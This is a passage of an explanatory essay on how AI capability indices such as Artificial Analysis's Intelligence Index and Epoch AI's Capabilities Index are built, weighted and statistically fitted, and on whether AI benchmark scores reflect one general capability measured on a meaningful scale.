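| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 24 |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because it scored zero on long-term memory and any product that includes a zero is zero. It comes out at 16 because Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth of full marks. A replacement a hundred times larger, still only 0.01% of full marks, would have given about 25. Nobody has measured GPT-5's long-term memory finely enough to choose between these values, so we can learn almost nothing about GPT-5 from the 16.

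Fourati's own measure is less sensitive to the constant but still penalizes a single very low score heavily. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would score 90 on the arithmetic mean and about 38 on Fourati's measure. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30, as Fourati does in a simulation, would lift its arithmetic mean from 58 to 61 and its geometric mean from 16 to about 55. It is hard to believe that one modest improvement would more than triple a system's general intelligence.

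As support, Fourati points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and that GPT-5's 24% is closer to those scores than 58% is. This is weak evidence because the designers of a puzzle set decide how hard the puzzles are, so there is no reason to expect a percentage on ARC-AGI-2 to match a percentage of human ability.

Fourati's data, which cover four models on 17 benchmarks, include a case where the choice of average reverses a ranking. GPT-5.1 has the higher arithmetic mean, 58.2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 56.5, but Claude has the higher geometric mean, about 42.3 to 39.7. On a single test of finding things on a computer screen, GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Claude scored 36.2, and that difference is enough to account for the reversal.

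Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the four models, scores 67 on Fourati's measure. The 17 benchmarks behind that score don't test long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 got zero, so the result doesn't mean Gemini 3 Pro is almost three times as general as GPT-5, which scored 24. As Fourati says, any such score reflects only the abilities the tests cover.

Which average is better depends on the question. The arithmetic mean will overstate the ability of a system with a serious weakness to replace a human employee in every part of a job. Strengths matter more when judging whether a system could do something dangerous, so one that is brilliant at hacking but has no long-term memory shouldn't get a reassuringly low score.

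### Can any choice of weights be justified?

Equal weights can favor one ability over another, even though they look neutral, because their effect depends on how someone has drawn the categories. In version 5.0.1, coding officially counts for 25%, but the science category includes Terminal-Bench-Science, which models also complete by running commands on a computer. Adding it to the two coding benchmarks brings the share of such work to 40%. A few months earlier, in version 4.3, the same company weighted the four categories at 30%, 20%, 30% and 20%, so it didn't consider equal weights the obvious choice then.

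Economic value is a more principled basis for the weights, and price statisticians already use it when they weight goods by household spending. Artificial Analysis has moved in this direction since version 4.0, which according to VentureBeat introduced tests of work that people get paid to do. Going further would mean weighting each kind of task by, say, the wages that employers pay for it. That would suit an economist who wants to know how much work AI could take over, but it would be much less useful to a security ministry. Few people earn a living by finding flaws in power-station software, so that task would get little weight, even though the ministry would care a great deal if AI systems became good at it.

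Another option is to ask experts to set the weights, as Stanford does for its ranking of countries. This at least makes the judgement visible, but a different panel would choose different weights. Experts may also have several reasons for their choices. Artificial Analysis gave private tests more weight in September partly because developers can't easily game them. That is a sensible reason to trust a test more, but it doesn't show that the skill being tested is more important.

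Evidence can prove weights wrong only if they are fitted to an outcome. A researcher would measure how well many models perform a real activity, such as handling insurance claims, and then find the weights that best predict that performance from benchmark scores. If the weights fail to predict the performance of new models, they are wrong. But with nine benchmarks that tend to rise together and perhaps twenty models, there is too little data to settle the weights, because very different sets will fit about equally well. Weights that work for insurance claims also may not work for chemistry. So weights can be justified for a particular purpose, but no set is correct for "intelligence" in general.

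### Does the index predict performance at work?

Artificial Analysis didn't derive its weights from such an outcome, but outsiders can check whether its index predicts one. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) compares version 3.0 of the index with a test of routine office tasks, such as searching text files, extracting figures from spreadsheets and querying databases. The test has 19 question templates, which a program fills with new random values each time so that models can't rely on memorised answers. Most models answered 4,560 questions.

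| Model | Intelligence Index 3.0 | Office tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Instruct 2507 | 45 | 88% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36 | 75% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507 | 30 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20 | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 11% |

The same models ranked first and last on both the index and the office tasks, but some models in between ranked very differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku was second to last on the index and second on the office tasks. Roig concludes that even a combination of standard benchmarks "fails as a useful gauge" for this kind of work.

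That is too strong. Roig doesn't report a correlation, but the published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.56 across the 24 models that have both scores, where 1 would mean an identical order. Without Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, it rises to about 0.86. Excluding those two after seeing the results isn't a fair way to defend the index, although Haiku's index score was only an estimate. Still, the index ordered most of these models fairly well and got two badly wrong. That may be good enough for a rough view of the field, but a company that used the index to draw up a shortlist would have missed the second-best model.

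The study has other limits. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a company that sells AI software to businesses and is promoting its own benchmark as a standard. The study tested mostly small or freely downloadable models from 2024 and 2025. Only two of the ten benchmarks in version 3.0 of the index tested multi-step work with tools. Such tasks make up most of version 5.0.1, so the newer version might do better on the same comparison.

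Roig's overall score is also an average and has the same weakness. The model Qwen3 14B, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, solved 59% of the office tasks overall, which sounds like a mediocre but usable assistant. But on the three templates that involved spreadsheet-style files, it solved only one of 720 questions. A business that works with such files would need the separate result. Artificial Analysis (2026) now publishes "Capability Indices" alongside its main index, with separate scores for areas such as using tools and reading long documents.

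## How can models be compared over years when tests wear out?

Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the benchmarks in its index because they saturate, and even very hard tests now saturate quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the tier's 50 research-level mathematics problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

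The two percentages come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected set of 43 problems as part of an update addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some early answers may therefore have been correct but marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. That can't explain most of a rise of more than 90 points, but a line joining the two figures on a chart would connect results from different tests.

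A test can also be too hard to be informative. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both do extremely well on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Each benchmark measures differences only within a limited range of ability, and AI models have progressed through several such ranges.

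An index that averages current tests has to replace them as they wear out, and scores from before and after a replacement aren't directly comparable. Globaia, whose online dashboard charts the AI race from 2023, stopped using the Intelligence Index in November 2026 because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models.

Linking an old series to a new one, as price statisticians do, works badly with averages of percentages. Between July and September 2026, revisions of the Intelligence Index lowered Claude Opus 5 from 61 to 51, Claude Fable 5 from 60 to 50 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 59 to 47. Subtracting 10 points from every old score would be right for the two Claude models but put Sol two points too high, and it would give a negative score to any model that had scored below 10. Multiplying every old score by 51/61 also leaves Sol more than two points too high. A better link has to account for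 how hard each test is.

### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Examiners face this difficulty whenever students sit different papers. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates test-takers' ability and tests' difficulty on one scale. If enough students sit both papers, their results reveal how much harder one is, and the examiner can then compare students who sat only one of them. Epoch AI applies the idea to AI in the ECI, with models as the students and benchmarks as the papers:

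performance = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise around that difficulty. The expected score is 50% when C equals D. It approaches 100% as C rises above D and 0% as C falls below D.

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the ARC-AGI visual puzzles have a slope of 0.21.

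| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Rearranging the formula gives the capability that a score p implies:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

A model whose only result is 72% on ARC-AGI gets a score of 145.4 + 0.94/0.21 ≈ 149.9, and one whose only result is 49% on WeirdML gets 145.4 − 0.04/0.08 = 144.9.

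If each score is off by five percentage points, the ARC-AGI estimate moves by a little over one point, to 148.8 or 151.2, and the WeirdML estimate moves by about 2.5 points, to 142.4 or 147.4. ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, is therefore more precise, but only near its own difficulty. Near saturation, a five-point error that turns 94% on ARC-AGI into 99% raises the estimate by almost nine points, from 158.5 to 167.3.

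Epoch includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalization. If a model qualifies, Epoch also keeps its scores outside that range.

### Estimating everything at once

Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so Epoch estimates them together with the capabilities. It uses models tested on several benchmarks to connect the other models.

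For example, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. An old model takes only the older benchmark, a new model takes only the newer one, and each scores 50%. A third model takes both and scores 80% on the older benchmark and 20% on the newer. By the formula, the third model's capability is 13.9 points above the older benchmark's difficulty and 13.9 points below the newer one's. The new model is therefore 27.7 points ahead of the old one, even though they have no test in common.

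Real scores don't fall exactly on the curve. Epoch treats each one as a random draw from a beta distribution, which produces only values between 0 and 1. The distribution's mean is the score the formula predicts, μ, and its standard deviation is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), where σ represents how noisy the benchmark is. With σ at 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, and just under 3 points when it is 98%.

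Near-perfect scores are less noisy, but they give less precise estimates of capability because the curve flattens faster than the noise shrinks. On ARC-AGI, 10 points of noise at the middle of the curve correspond to about 2 ECI points, while 3 points of noise at 98% correspond to about 7. Epoch limits scores to between 0.001 and 0.999 before fitting, since a perfect score would otherwise imply infinite capability.

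The calculation gives a range of plausible capabilities for each model. Epoch publishes the average as the score, with a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical assumptions hold. None of those assumptions concerns release dates, developers or computing power, so the method doesn't assume that scores rise over time.

The test results don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave every prediction unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores have no uncertainty interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

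Epoch AI acknowledges that the scale is arbitrary and that a score means nothing in isolation. It says that differences between scores do have meaning, and that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The formula supports this in a limited sense, because a 10-point gain multiplies a model's ratio of right to wrong answers on ARC-AGI by e^2.1, or about 8, wherever the model starts on the scale. The formula does not show whether equal steps on the tests are equal steps in anything outside them.

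### How well one number fits the results

Ho and colleagues described a simpler form of the method in 2025, without the Bayesian statistics that now produce the intervals. Google DeepMind, whose models are scored by the index, funded the paper, and two of the five authors work there. Epoch AI says it has full rights over the ECI, and it publishes the code.

The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. Some scores came from tests that Epoch ran itself under consistent conditions. Others came from outside reports, where the harness (the software around a model during a test) often differed between models.

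Ho and colleagues checked how closely their fitted scores matched the real ones. One capability number per model accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the team calculated them from the same scores it used to fit the method.

A comparison with METR's time horizons, the task lengths in its chart, is more independent. The team used about 60% of the models that METR had measured to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested the line on the others. The line accounted for 85% of the variation, against a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. So the combined score contains information that most of its components lack. The results changed little when the team varied the minimum number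 of benchmarks per model.

Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies aim for different strengths, and they accept that one number can't fully describe a model.

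They also tried to measure how fast better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. Any limit on training compute would have to be corrected for this. Their central estimate is a sixfold reduction each year, but it is based on three families of Meta's Llama models. The plausible range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50, so a regulator could hardly base a limit on the estimate.

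### An alarm for acceleration

If AI systems began to speed up AI research, the capability trend should steepen. Ho and colleagues tested whether their method would detect this. They generated artificial data in which capability suddenly began to grow two, four or eight times as fast while benchmarks got harder at a steady rate. They estimated capability from the resulting scores, fitted two joined lines to the estimates for the leading models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was sufficiently steeper than the first.

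When noise was moderate and every model accelerated, the procedure detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise had a larger effect than any other factor tested. Raising it eightfold made detection take about four times as long, while the size of the acceleration made little difference.

The procedure's weakness is that it often raises false alarms. When the team generated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. If a real doubling occurred in 20 of every 100 periods, a procedure that caught all 20 would, at the average rate, also raise an alarm in about 30 of the other 80, so three in five alarms would be false. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations that people should investigate with other evidence.

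In their real data, the frontier rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before, just short of the factor of 2 they had set for a detection.

### The speedup of 2024

Epoch AI repeated the analysis on the ECI with data from December 2021 to December 2025. It compared how well a single straight line and two lines joined at a break fit the 17 models that had set a new record. The best-fitting break was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. Epoch reports this as a 90% acceleration, although the increase calculated from the two slopes is 85%.

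Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared them using two standard measures that penalize extra complexity. Two lines scored better on both. Epoch then drew 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models, and two lines scored better in 90% of them on one measure and about 80% on the other. The size of the speedup and the date of the break are much less certain. The 90% range is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speedup and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break.

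Some of that uncertainty comes from the early models, which have taken few of the tests that now matter:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |

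GPT-4's interval is 18 points wide, which is more than two years of progress at the old pace. Errors in the early scores may be partly correlated, so the slope before 2024 is probably less uncertain than the individual intervals imply. Epoch still advises caution about single estimates from before 2023.

Epoch links the speedup to the rise of step-by-step reasoning models and to laboratories' growing use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The dates fit this explanation only loosely. OpenAI released o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models, on 12 September 2024, after Epoch's range for the break ended. A sudden jump that autumn could make the break look earlier than it was, because the two trend lines have to meet. Progress may also have been speeding up already. Epoch found a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons, of 40%, and its date of October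 2024 fits the explanation better.

Epoch hasn't compared the break with a smoothly accelerating curve, and 17 points may be too few to tell them apart. There is good evidence that AI progress was faster in 2025 than in 2022, but much weaker evidence that it sped up abruptly in one particular month.

### The record in November 2026

In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated that the ECI frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this score was above the trend for reasoning models, but they note that it is only one data point.

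One data point can change whether a forecast looks accurate. A year earlier, Ho and colleagues forecast that the frontier would rise by 0.55 of their units a year, with a range of 0.45 to 0.67. The 20 ECI points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 equal 0.84 of those units, so the forecast amounts to about 13 ECI points a year, with a range of 11 to 16. Starting from Gemini 3 Pro's 154 in November 2025, that implies a record of about 165 to 170 a year later. The record was 169 on 8 November, within that range, but a single release raised it to 174 the next day.

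Claims about which model leads are even less reliable. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader on the ECI has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises by less than two points in seven weeks. Gemini 3 Pro's interval was almost seven points wide, so some of those changes were probably noise.

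Epoch has switched to Bayesian statistics (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so it can now estimate how likely it is that one model is more capable than another. It puts the probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and the probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. A league table would rank Astra above both models without showing this difference in certainty.

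### Artificial Analysis adds a second index

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis adopted the same family of methods for a Progress Index, which it publishes beside the Intelligence Index. The company says the new index is meant to put models released years apart on one scale that stays consistent over time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses the Progress Index for charts over time, including those that compare countries or track the falling price of a given level of capability, and the Intelligence Index, with its nine current benchmarks, for ranking the latest models.

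The Progress Index and the ECI draw on different evidence. Artificial Analysis uses only its own evaluations, so testing conditions should vary less between models. Epoch AI also uses developers' reports and independent leaderboards, which gives it a wider range of tests but less control over them. It admits that developers may report only flattering results, and says it reduces this problem by running tests itself and by using leaderboards that publish every result.

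Artificial Analysis plots each model at the effort setting where it scores highest. This setting controls how much computation the model uses for each answer, so part of any rise in scores may come from models using more computation.

Scores on the two indexes can't be compared directly because each index has its own arbitrary scale. A fair comparison would use models that appear on both to convert one scale into the other, then check whether the two series change slope at the same time. Agreement would be reassuring, but it would not be independent confirmation, because both organisations have used some of the same benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond.

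### Weak links between old and new tests

Comparing a 2022 model with a 2026 one depends on the models in between. In the earlier example, the gap between the old and new models was 27.7 points. If the connecting model had scored 85% on the older test instead of 80%, the gap would have been 31.2 points. One such error matters little when dozens of models connect the tests, because errors in different directions cancel out.

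Errors in the same direction don't cancel. If the training data for most of the connecting models included answers to the older test, those models' scores on it would be too high. The newer test would then look harder than it is, so the index would overrate models that scored well on it and exaggerate progress.

Epoch makes comparisons between earlier models more reliable by keeping tests that no longer distinguish leading models. These include GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU and WinoGrande, according to its reply to a reader in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Comparisons between the most recent models are harder to improve. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because nearly every model was still scoring close to zero, where the curve relating capability to score is flat.

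An index's maintainers therefore have to add a new test while the old one still works, so that some models get middling scores on both. The blogger datamager, who recalculated Artificial Analysis's past results on a single scale, suggests keeping at least three tests harder than the frontier and replacing any that seem likely to saturate within six months. By datamager's count, only two were harder than the frontier at the time.

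Another weakness is that Epoch uses overall benchmark scores, while item response theory normally uses the result on each question. Many developers don't publish results in that detail. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would nearly double its influence on the index, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Unlike the Intelligence Index, the ECI has no published list of weights, but decisions about what counts as one benchmark still affect its scores.

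### Specialised models

Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from November 2023, scored 92.7 in Epoch's data of December 2025. LLaMA-13B, a small general-purpose model that Meta released nine months earlier, scored 96.5. Their uncertainty intervals overlap a great deal, and the difference would have been a poor reason to choose LLaMA-13B as a programming assistant.

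Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These matter even for general-purpose models, whose rankings can differ by field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The separate indices help only where good tests exist, and Epoch requires at least two benchmarks in a field before calculating a score for that field.

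### Past scores that keep moving

Astra's score had risen from 166 to 169 by November. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks jointly, so new results can change a model's score even if its own results stay the same. Epoch says that values may shift slightly and that it may revisit the two anchors. Bogaart and colleagues report that the move to Bayesian statistics changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

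For a researcher this is ordinary revision, like the revisions economists accept in figures for national output. Rankings and the broad trend change little. When Epoch added older models for its study of the 2024 speedup, only one model moved by as much as five places, from 97th to 102nd.

A three-point difference in ECI could determine whether a regulation applies to a model. If a legal duty had applied to every model with an ECI of 168 or more, Astra would have been exempt at 166 and covered at 169. Its developer could fairly object that the model had reached the threshold because of someone else's test results.

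Lawmakers could avoid this by naming a fixed edition of the index, with its benchmarks, difficulties and slopes frozen. Every model would then keep its score unless someone tested it again. But the frozen benchmarks would still saturate, and an edition built around the tests of July 2025 would have lost FrontierMath Tier 4 to saturation by September 2026.

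## Is there one general capability, and does it have a unit?

The ECI gives each model a single number for capability and treats a point as the same amount anywhere on the scale. These are separate assumptions, and either can fail without the other. Finishing places in a race put the runners in a single order, for example, but don't measure the gaps between them. A parcel's weight and length each have a good unit, but no single number covers both.

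### How a common factor shows up in test scores

Principal component analysis can be applied to a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, after rescaling the columns so that the scores in each are equally spread out. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

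If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, the first component captures a lot. When n benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, its share of the total variation is

share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

For twelve unrelated benchmarks the share is 1/12, or about 8%. If they all correlate at 0.79, it is 81%.

The idea of a single general capability comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests correlate, and proposed a "general intelligence" to explain the correlation. In human testing, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). In AI models it usually accounts for more.

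In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used principal components to reduce many benchmark scores to a few numbers per model, then used those numbers to predict how models would do on other tasks. Ilić and Gignac found a strong common factor in the scores of 591 models the same year.

Newer studies also find a single general capability. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) tested every model on the same 109,564 questions, so its data has no missing scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) both used Artificial Analysis's scores, so their results are not independent of each other.

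| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | almost 70% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 (counting effort settings separately) | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The common factor also extends across subjects. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, compared with 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category.

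Part of this is due to the passage of time. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a table that spans several years will show high correlations even if current models have quite different strengths. Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting from each score the value predicted by the model's release date. In a three-factor analysis, the leading factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. The adjustment also removes real progress, because later models are better partly for reasons that improve performance on everything.

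Model size is another candidate. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. According to Zhu, allowing for size lowered the average correlation between the tests in that study from 0.64 to 0.48, which leaves much of the agreement between them unexplained.

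Krakauer suggests that the common factor has been weakening since models began to reason step by step. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variation fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among models released from September 2024. But the later group has only four models, which can differ in at most three independent directions. The first component would therefore account for at least a third of the variation even if the tests were unrelated, and usually much more. Krakauer accepts that the group is too small to confirm the change.

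### What is left over: "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in scores that the common factor doesn't explain. It uses the data behind the ECI, restricted to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variation, with a positive weight on every benchmark listed. That share is smaller than in the other studies, perhaps because Epoch's collection is more varied and includes games, video and computer-aided design. Epoch filled in the many missing scores using the five most similar models, which tends to strengthen existing patterns.

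The second component was only about as large as chance would produce in random data of the same shape. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual physics puzzles and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all OpenAI's.

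The component is small, but it is unlikely to be noise. The calculation had no information about who made the models, yet the five at the top all come from one company and the five at the bottom all come from another, which would be very unlikely by chance. The pattern also matches Anthropic's known priority, which is programming and other work that a model carries out over many steps. So a single number describes these models well but misses a real difference between two of the leading developers.

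### People break the single scale

The misfit is much larger when people take the tests. Most people get nearly full marks on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles but do no better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse.

A single scale cannot reproduce a pattern in which people beat a model on ARC-AGI but lose to it on GPQA. Skilled people without specialist training score about 22% on GPQA's hardest set, slightly below chance, and the best model scores about 95%. In the ECI formula, a higher capability means a higher expected score on every benchmark. If people beat a model on ARC-AGI, the formula must therefore give them the higher capability and predict that they will beat it on GPQA too.

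In late summer 2026, a team of researchers posted an extension of the ECI that gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty d and four positive weights, which set how much each ability counts towards the score. Leaving out an allowance for guessing, the formula is

performance = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d))

The test-takers are AI models and nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The team named the axes after seeing which benchmarks defined them:

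| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | about level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | unknown, since no leading model has taken most of these old tests |

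When the team left out some scores and used the formula to predict them, four axes did far better than one, with a gain of about 1,000, give or take 33, on the statistical measure used for such comparisons. This is strong evidence against putting people and AI models on one scale, but weaker evidence about AI models alone, because the comparison includes the human scores that one axis can't fit.

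The evidence for exactly four axes is also weaker than the evidence for more than one. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and at first repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of axes. The team got stable axes only after assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four runs in ten placed the human groups differently, and some forecasts of when AI would overtake people shifted by years as a result.

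### A property of models or of their makers?

Epoch's analysis offers two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each must be developed separately, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

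There are precedents for both explanations. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models overtook specialised systems at many language tasks after training mainly to predict text. The link with model size also favours the deep explanation, since a developer who enlarges a model isn't working on each benchmark separately.

Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data also supports this explanation, although developers might buy such data even if the skills it teaches carried over to other tasks. A direct test would be an unusual task that no developer has trained for. If scores on it followed the common factor, that would support the deep explanation.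 But outsiders don't know what the models have trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

Both explanations are probably partly right. To the extent that the common factor reflects shared priorities, it will last only as long as those priorities do. A laboratory that put most of its effort into biology, for instance, could produce a model whose general score badly understated its ability in that field.

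### The same progress on two charts

Even if one dimension is good enough, it needs a unit before anyone can speak of the size of an advance. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. Saying that something has doubled also requires a true zero, which Celsius lacks, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

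Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that AI capability has no interval scale. The record ECI score has risen in a fairly straight line since 2024, which looks like steady improvement, while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. ECI scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, so the two charts show nearly the same trend on different vertical scales.

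The ECI's straight-line trend can also be turned into an exponential curve by plotting models' ratio of right to wrong answers instead. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a gain of 15 ECI points multiplies that ratio by e^(0.21 × 15), or about 23.

Treating every minute of time horizon as the same amount of capability leads to an odd conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. By that measure, the 426-minute gain was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings, a large step but of an ordinary kind.

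Lewis suggests that the logarithm might be the better choice because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A doctoral student in mathematics may finish in hours what would take an amateur weeks, but few people would say the student is a hundred times as able. The choice still depends on what the number is for, since an employer who pays by the hour has good reason to care about hours rather than their logarithm.

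### Where the ECI's equal steps come from

Epoch calls the ECI scale linear. Which steps count as equal depends on the S-shaped curve Epoch uses to link capability to scores. If four successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark, the three steps between them are nearly equal under that curve. If capability and score were instead related by a straight line, the steps would be 23, 15 and 7 points, and progress would appear to be slowing sharply.

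The two shapes fit the data almost equally well. Ho and colleagues tried both, and by Lewis's account they explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores. Lewis admits that the choice has little effect on the broad trend, because many benchmarks of different difficulty overlap and few models score near the top or bottom on all of them.

The more serious problem is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of their day, so progress looks faster or slower depending on how finely the new tests separate the new models. Epoch's method can correct for this, but only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve, shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores can only be used to rank models.

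This bears on the speedup that Epoch dated to April 2024. Around then, developers began to release reasoning models and researchers began publishing many new tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Tests that suit the new models could therefore have exaggerated the acceleration. METR's results don't settle the matter, because METR combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and progress speeds up at about the point where the longer tasks take over. Lewis rightly calls the argument far from conclusive, since the same pattern would appear if the new tests separated models more sharply and the method had corrected for it properly.

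Even a perfect interval scale for answering questions wouldn't be an interval scale for capability. A pupil who gets six out of ten answers right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but nobody would call the first pupil 50% better.

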